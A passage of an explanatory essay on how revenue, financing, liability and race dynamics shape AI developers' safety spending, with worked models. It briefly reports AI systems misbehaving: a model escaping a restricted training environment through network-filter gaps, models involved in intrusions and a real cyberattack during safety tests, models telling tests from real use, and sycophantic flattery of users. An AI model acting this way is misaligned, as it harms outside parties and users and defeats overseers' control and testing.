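Outsiders cannot see the budgets that would help separate these explanations, but the companies' future behaviour may give some clues. A company interested mainly in prestige would turn to something else once new proofs stopped making headlines, while one preparing to automate research would continue for as long as the methods were useful in its own work. The results also owe something to researchers who love mathematics and may have had considerable freedom to choose their projects.

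The proofs show that direct sales do not predict everything an AI company will do. They are much weaker evidence that companies will do unprofitable work in general, because mathematical results can bring fame and are easy to check, unlike most neglected work. A model that helps a nurse in a language with 50,000 speakers would win no prizes, and a computer could not easily check its advice. Apertus covers many small languages, but its developers had public money and did not need the speakers to become customers.

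## How revenue and deployment affect the speed of progress

Revenue may also affect how fast AI improves. The usual argument is that a more capable model brings in more revenue and makes investors more confident, and the developer spends the resulting money on computing power to build a still more capable model. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop". If the argument is right, selling products speeds up research, and a laboratory with nothing to sell will fall behind unless it has another source of funding.

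### The loop as a calculation

A simple model helps to show when the loop can keep itself going. Let *R* be a developer's revenue in a year, *F* the money it gets from investors and lenders, *C* its spending on computing power, and *A* the capability of its models. Then

*C_t* = *s* × *R_t* + *F_t*

*A_(t+1)* = log₂ *C_t*

*R_(t+1)* = *k* × 2^(*A_(t+1)*)

The developer spends a share *s* of its revenue on computing, plus any money outsiders provide. Each doubling of that spending raises capability by one step, and each step doubles revenue. Together, these two relationships give *R_(t+1)* = *k* × *C_t*, where *R* is revenue, *C* is spending on computing, and *k* is the revenue that a dollar of computing brings in a year later.

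Suppose *s* is 0.6 (roughly Anthropic's recent ratio), *k* is 2, and outsiders add 90 cents for every dollar of revenue. Revenue then triples every year, because 2 × (0.6 + 0.9) = 3. The table compares this with a case where all outside funding stops in year 2 (figures in billions of dollars).

| Year | Revenue, steady funding | Computing, steady funding | Revenue, funding stops | Computing, funding stops |
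|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 90 | 135 | 36 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 270 | 405 | 43.2 | 25.9 |

Revenue in year 2 is unaffected because it comes from the previous year's computing. By year 4, revenue is only 16% of what it would have been, and the computing bought since year 1 adds 0.8 steps of capability instead of 4.8.

The company still grows by 20% a year without outside money, because *k* × *s* is 1.2. If a dollar of computing brought in only $1.50 the next year, *k* × *s* would be 0.9 and revenue would shrink by 10% a year. So customer revenue alone can keep the loop going only if *k* × *s* is above 1. The assumption that each step of capability doubles revenue is also optimistic. If each step added only 50%, growth would slow every year even with steady funding.

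### What the companies earn and owe

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Their combined annualised revenue roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and had grown by another factor of 3.5 by August 2026.

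Anthropic published more exact figures in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it updated on November 2, shortly before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, a rate that would still increase revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so customers received part of the benefit of better models.

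Revenue is also a weaker sign of capability than the loop implies. You and Bye expect that sales would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers have not yet adopted the current ones.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. (Estimates based on the October version of the prospectus were nearer $800 billion.) Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, spreads this over about two decades, an average of $45 billion a year. That is not far above the present rate, which is close to $40 billion a year according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The payments will probably be uneven, though, and unlike the company in the table, Anthropic cannot cut its computing bill whenever revenue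 falls short.

OpenAI relies more on outside money. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than a year's revenue at the August rate. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing had reduced demand for its shares.

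### Who lends the money

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier that earns more when developers use more of these chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection, which also ranks last for repayment. Another $15.2 billion pays for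 five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. That seems fair for 2026, since lenders provided money before the revenue had arrived. But most of them also wanted a promise from a richer company, and those companies' finances are under strain too. Epoch AI estimated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

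They cover the difference partly by issuing bonds. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system. Some of the lending also depends on guarantees from suppliers that profit from it. Google, for example, designs chips that Anthropic uses, rents it computing power, and guarantees the rent on its data centres.

If lenders lost confidence, they could therefore cut *F* for several developers at once. The cut would take time to affect research, because data centres already under construction would still open. Lenders expect to release about $24 billion of the chip loan in stages by the summer of 2027.

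### Chips for customers or for research

Developers need chips both for research and for serving users, and a chip cannot do both at once. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Around $5 billion of the 2024 total went to research and training. In 2025, roughly half went to serving users, although Epoch AI has also used a figure of about 40%. Assuming an even split, the share for research and training fell from nearly three-quarters to half, but the amount rose from around $5 billion to about $8 billion.

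Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers, and earned $4.5 billion in revenue. After the cost of serving customers, $1.8 billion was left, which equals 44% of the research computing bill, before paying staff. Investors covered the rest, so in 2025, at least, Anthropic's research computing depended more on their willingness to fund it than on customers' payments.

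That has probably changed. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. It lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice and took a $2.0 billion charge for donations. Rijo quotes the company as saying that computing power on short contracts costs significantly more than the same capacity on long ones. A developer that runs short of chips can often get more by paying a higher price.

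But the supply of chips limits how much computing power money can buy. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the world total would grow by a third every year, which cannot last long. More efficient software helps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the same chips could do nearly 80% more work for customers.

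### What developers learn from users

Users also provide data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained largely on requests customers had typed into an earlier service. Hired workers wrote and ranked the answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A laboratory without customers could hire the same workers, but it would have to guess what people wanted to ask.

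Wide use also uncovers rare failures. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of every million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 such mistakes daily, but users will suffer the consequences and the developer still has to notice them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could also go unnoticed until deployment.

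Some of this learning needs no outside users. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic went through its researchers' sessions with Claude and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It then asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. But the exercise shows that a developer with thousands of skilled employees has a useful supply of data before it sells anything.

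### Coding tools and the automation of research

Help with programming sells well, and AI researchers need it too. This overlap is partly luck, because the products would have done much less for research if customers had mainly wanted travel advice.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the company asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

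In a more controlled test, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 it made the program run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. However, the test fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

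The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that scores on a combined benchmark have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

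*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This suggests a second, shorter loop in which a better model helps build the next one without a customer or lender in between. In the recurrence, this help raises *k*. If *k* rose from 2 to 3, the company that lost its outside funding would grow by 80% a year instead of 20%.

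However, the estimate is shaky because it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious of the redactions and mentions them alongside the company's plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

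#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus presents automated research as a business need. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the October version closely, describes "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, as the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The November version adds a warning that Anthropic may "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company bases this on internal estimates and its expectations for its next models, and says no current model has reached that point. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), it also tells investors that capabilities could improve faster than its safety measures, and that it has failed to notice large speed-ups promptly in the past. The company does not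 intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and is considering changing its policy to keep people in control.

A prospectus has to attract buyers and protect the company from lawsuits, so Anthropic had reason to make its technology sound powerful and to mention every danger it could think of. But exaggerating its plans in a prospectus would be a legal risk, and the plan fits what Anthropic has reported about its own engineers. If Anthropic is serious about the plan, competition for customers gives it a reason to automate research quickly, whatever its researchers would prefer, and may leave it less money to spend on safety.

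### Progress without a product

Some of the best-known results in AI came from teams with no mass product. AlphaGo learned first from recorded games between strong amateurs and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Developers can train a system without users' data when a computer can check the result, as in Go or mathematics.

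AlphaGo and DeepSeek's early models relied on profits from other businesses, so a laboratory doesn't need a product of its own if another business pays for the chips.

Expected profit can also fund AI development. An investor might pay $5 billion for a stake with a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100 billion in ten years. The expected return is about 7% a year, even if the laboratory has no customers until then. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion in roughly this way. But $8 billion would cover only about two months of OpenAI's planned computing costs for 2026.

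A research lab may not need to spend as much as a company to match its results. Final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest went to experiments and other research. More money pays for more experiments and probably brings results earlier, but a competitor that learns which experiments worked can repeat the result for much less. Bengio and colleagues also find that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, although larger training runs still help.

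### If the strongest models stay in-house

A developer might decide that its best model is too dangerous or too useful to release, but withholding it creates other hazards. Suppose the developer always waits a year before selling each model. Its revenue then depends on its computing from two years earlier, and with steady funding, revenue grows by a factor of √3 (about 1.7) a year instead of 3. Using the new models internally would have to raise *k* from 2 to 6 to make up for the delay.

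That assumes customers will wait. If a rival releases something better, they may leave, which would make the loss larger. If every leading developer holds back, customers have no better model to switch to, and sales of older models can keep growing as more businesses adopt them.

Short delays in releasing a model seem to do little damage to a company's revenue. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders had it, and then the company gave it to selected organisations to find flaws in their software. Anthropic's revenue still grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from other models. This was a mild test, however, because the delay lasted only a few months, the market was booming, and Anthropic had plenty of other products to sell.

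Holding a model back also frees the chips that would have served it, but the developer learns less about how the model fails in ordinary use. If the model is remarkable, the developer could keep investors interested by letting them examine it in private, much as Nvidia examined Safe Superintelligence's research before investing.

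## Why firms may spend too little on safety, and when they do not

Caution costs an AI developer money and time. Testing takes staff and chips, and while the tests run a rival may release something better. The usual argument that companies will be less careful than the public would like goes as follows:

1. Making AI safer costs money or time.
2. Part of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the company.
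3. Companies choose whatever brings them the most profit.
4. A company will therefore stop spending on safety once another dollar would save the company itself less than a dollar, even if it would save outsiders far more.

Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. A factory's pollution of a river is the textbook example.

Safety work usually puts a firm at a disadvantage to rivals that skip it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring the company's models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work on the same chips. But some safety research also helps firms build products. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, points out that training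 on human feedback, which began as a way to make models behave as people intend, was also key to the first AI assistants.

The third premise is too strong, since the people who run AI companies want things besides profit, and some companies have governing bodies meant to resist shareholders. But the argument still works for any company that gives its own losses more weight than other people's.

### Harm larger than the company

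Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and under limited liability its shareholders lose at most what they invested. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that people who could not pay for the worst accident they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

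Suppose an AI accident would do $2 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $1 billion would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. On average the precaution saves society 0.5% of $2 trillion, or $10 billion, so it is well worth buying. The company, however, will buy it only if

Δ*p* × min(*D*, *W*) > *c*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in probability, *D* is the harm, *W* is the most that courts could take from the company, and *c* is the cost of the precaution.

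| Value of the company (*W*) | Average saving to the company | Does it buy the $1 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion | $500 million | No |
| $1.4 trillion | $7 billion | Yes |

The last row uses the valuation at which Anthropic was planning to sell its shares. A more valuable company can lose more in court, so it has more reason to be careful. But this company would still refuse an $8 billion precaution worth $10 billion to society. If victims had only a one-in-ten chance of proving who had harmed them, the company would expect to save only $700 million, so it would refuse the cheaper precaution too.

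A research lab with little money has even less to lose in court than a company, whoever funds it. Its advantage, if it has one, is that its staff may care about harm to outsiders even when the harm doesn't affect the lab.

The threat of lawsuits gives developers no reason to prevent the worst accidents, because nobody could sue after a disaster that killed much of humanity. A developer's owners would have some reason to avoid such a disaster, since they would suffer too, but they would weigh only their own losses.

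### Safety that customers pay for

The business that uses an AI model is often the first to be harmed by its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The sum was less than C$1,000, but an airline that expects many such cases has good reason to pay for a more reliable chatbot.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far this reason applies. One provider supplies an AI system to several competing clients, such as travel agencies. The AI lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each client over the fee. The clients can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

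A client's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* reflects how expensive accidents are, *k* is the client's own safety data, and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a client's work less well than the client's own. A higher *β* means that accidents fall faster as data increases.

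Tsoy finds that clients invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes business from other agencies, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. Suppose five clients offer fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical) and *β* is 1. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each client's model ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, but about 3% less than would maximise that profit and consumers' gains from the service combined.

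The provider may invest too little in safety because its fees recover only part of the benefit that a safer model brings to all its clients. If both sides bargain equally well, *ρ* is 0.5, and clients pay a flat fee, the provider supplies about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, provided clients also do some training themselves. If the five clients pay by the token, the figure is about 18%, because per-token fees raise their costs and reduce their sales. Together, the clients would be willing to pay for more safety, but each one negotiates separately.

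Tsoy assumes that the provider pays nothing for accidents and suffers no damage to its reputation, although the results are similar when the provider is liable. The main version also has only one provider, whereas a real client can threaten to switch from OpenAI to Anthropic. More importantly, the model covers mistakes that become rarer with more training data and cost the client money, but not catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that describes its refund policy correctly, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power station.

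#### What accidents cost in practice

Investors sometimes punish a visible mistake quickly. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after promotional material showed its chatbot Bard making an error about a space telescope. Some of that fall probably reflected a wider fear that Google was behind in AI.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, suffered more lasting damage. California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. GM gave cost and competition as its reasons, but the accident had taken the cars off the road for months. A regulator imposed the largest immediate penalty, so the case is weaker evidence of what customers would have done on their own.

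Accidents during research seem to cost a developer less. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had been involved in three intrusions during safety tests, according to an article from the Chinese financial news service Yicai, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The company's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. It might have grown faster without the disclosure, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

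Reputation also encourages safety only if people find out when a company skips precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions is faster but may be exposed and lose all its customers. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Skipping them is then more profitable on average, even before counting the money saved, if the chance of exposure is below one in six. Outsiders can often see how a chatbot behaves, but they are much less likely to find out how long the company tested it.

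### When being first matters most

Competition for customers can make travel agencies more careful, but a race to build a powerful technology first can have the opposite effect.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman introduced the standard model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the careful ones.

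Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ, and *e* measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The leader can then afford a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If both teams minded losing as much as a disaster, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

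This calculation does not include money, so two university laboratories that cared enough about winning would behave just as badly as two companies. The profit motive makes matters worse only to the extent that it makes losing more painful or brings more teams into the race.

#### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race to AGI. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to doom.

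They also find that once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose three firms compete for a $300 billion prize, each with an equal chance of winning. There is a 40% chance of a disaster, which would cancel the prize and cost each firm $200 billion. Each firm can expect to gain 60% of $100 billion and lose 40% of $200 billion, an average loss of $20 billion. If one firm drops out, the risk falls to 35%, but that firm gives up its chance at the prize and still faces the disaster, so its average loss is $70 billion. Each firm therefore stays in, although all three would be better off if none of them raced.

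The disaster affects a firm's decision only through the five percentage points of risk that its own participation adds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more extreme conclusion. If a disaster is equally bad for a firm whoever causes it, and somebody else will go ahead anyway, the disaster does not deter the firm, however large it is. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will go ahead whatever the firm does. A firm that could slow its rivals by slowing down itself would have much more reason to do so.

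Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that if a firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. The commitment is hard to make convincing if competitors believe the firm could gain by quietly breaking it.

When there are few enough firms that each still expects to gain from AGI, more computing power lets them spend more on both safety and speed, so limiting chips would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. When there are many firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, and limiting them reduces the danger. The researchers also see a role for a cautious public competitor, and UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as moving in that direction. But Switzerland's Apertus model is so far behind the leading models that private developers have little reason to change their pace because of it.

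#### Is the prize or the externality to blame?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of a commercial prize from that of the externality. In the model, three labs divide their chips between research, safety and customers. Racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the labs' research to maximise their joint gains, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%.

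Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs chose the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk if Gan removes it before the externality, but less if the externality goes first. The average across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest therefore accounts for roughly half the gap in these cases, and a policy that dealt only with liability would leave much of the gap in place.

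In Gan's model, spending more on safety also reduces risk less than slowing down does. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its chips to safety would lower the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. One lab's restraint achieves some of what a common rule would, but its rivals slow down only partway. Gan is therefore less hopeful about voluntary commitments than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are, though both agree racing firms could gain from a rule that binds them all.

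Modellers disagree more about whether openness between rivals makes them safer. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams can behave more dangerously when they know each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions. But the teams in their model choose only once, while real companies can watch and respond to one another for years. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a newer analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, *Racing to Ruin*, in which rival firms can slow down together if they have enough trust and transparency.

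*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. A taste for risk did not by itself explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. The result suggests that people who dislike risk can still end up taking a lot of it, although the participants, unlike firms, had no safety teams and no reputations to protect.

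### What the companies did under pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days, according to staff and outside testers. Some had less than a week for tests before one planned release, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months before its launch in 2023. The testers blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

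Both could be right, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation does little to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the process. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, and it did not show that the shorter tests had missed anything serious.

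In the same month, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

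The clause fits the race models closely, because it makes OpenAI's caution depend partly on its least careful competitor. It could also discourage that competitor from cutting safeguards, since doing so would gain it less of a lead if OpenAI might follow. The clause only permits exceptions, so whether it has either effect depends on how OpenAI uses it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version dropped that promise as a general rule, separated the steps Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added public safety goals and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.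 According to Time, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This is probably the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, since Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason. It is weaker evidence about profit, because a charity that believed it was more careful than its rivals and wanted to stay among the leading developers could make the same argument as Kaplan. The new reports may also do more good than a promise that Anthropic would have abandoned when it mattered. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic gave up its promise as it came to have more to lose.

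#### Calls to slow down together

A few months later, both companies were asking for ways to slow the whole industry. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. It warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026). Yenişafak's *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company would support a pause only if other leading developers joined and outsiders could verify that they had.

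In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI said it would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

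Some observers were suspicious of the timing of OpenAI and Anthropic's warnings about AI risks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) points out that both companies released new flagship models and filed confidential papers to sell shares in the same fortnight as the warnings. A company can benefit from describing its product as extremely powerful, and rules that are expensive to follow may hurt smaller competitors more. The danger may also be overstated. The Internet Governance Project disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If it is right, a general slowdown would mostly delay useful products.

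A less cynical explanation, from the race models, is that a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, just as each of the three firms in the example would prefer that nobody raced. Pachocki comes close to this position. He writes that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily the right collective choice, yet OpenAI is concentrating on AI that can improve itself because he sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier". He also says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he wants widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce.

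A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else, so these statements cannot show how it would behave if slowing down required a sacrifice. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord includes safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

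### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI did slow down by itself that summer. In July, one of its safety evaluations had turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller tests. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. The company said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

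OpenAI did not publish the cost of the pause. Two weeks' worth of all the computing it planned to buy in 2026 would come to about $1.9 billion, but the pause covered only part of its training, and the company could use some of the idle chips for other work. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. Work on customer-facing products continued, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon. He said the delay would affect later releases, according to 刘.

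The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. 刘 reports that some investors were disappointed with the company's growth compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A company that cared only about its next quarterly figures would have had good reason not to announce a delay.

The pause could still have been profitable in the longer term. Another attack on an outside company might have brought lawsuits, driven away business customers or led the government to intervene. Some commentators online suspected that OpenAI was using safety as marketing, or as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume. But the company described specific changes to its research systems,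 which an excuse would not have required.

The episode contradicts the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. It is weaker evidence on whether one company's restraint encourages others to slow down, because the pause was short and followed OpenAI's own accident.

On September 20 an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in its network filters, and OpenAI again paused training on its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Both pauses followed accidents. A company can learn from accidents of that size, but promises like Anthropic's were originally meant to make a developer stop before the first serious one.

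## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. A sycophantic model might praise a hopeless business plan, accept a wrong date because the user seems sure of it, or tell someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

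Sycophancy has both a commercial and a technical explanation. Companies want people to keep using their chatbots, and people may return more often to one that flatters them. But a model can also learn to flatter during ordinary post-training, even at a lab that doesn't sell anything.

### From ratings to behaviour

Besides paying people to compare answers, developers can collect ratings from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They can also track what users do next, such as whether they return the following day.

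Nobody can rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer B to answer A with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r_B* − *r_A*)))

If 70% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering answer's score ends up about 0.85 higher. The score reflects what people chose but not why, so an answer they liked because it was correct can earn the same reward as one they liked because it praised their poetry.

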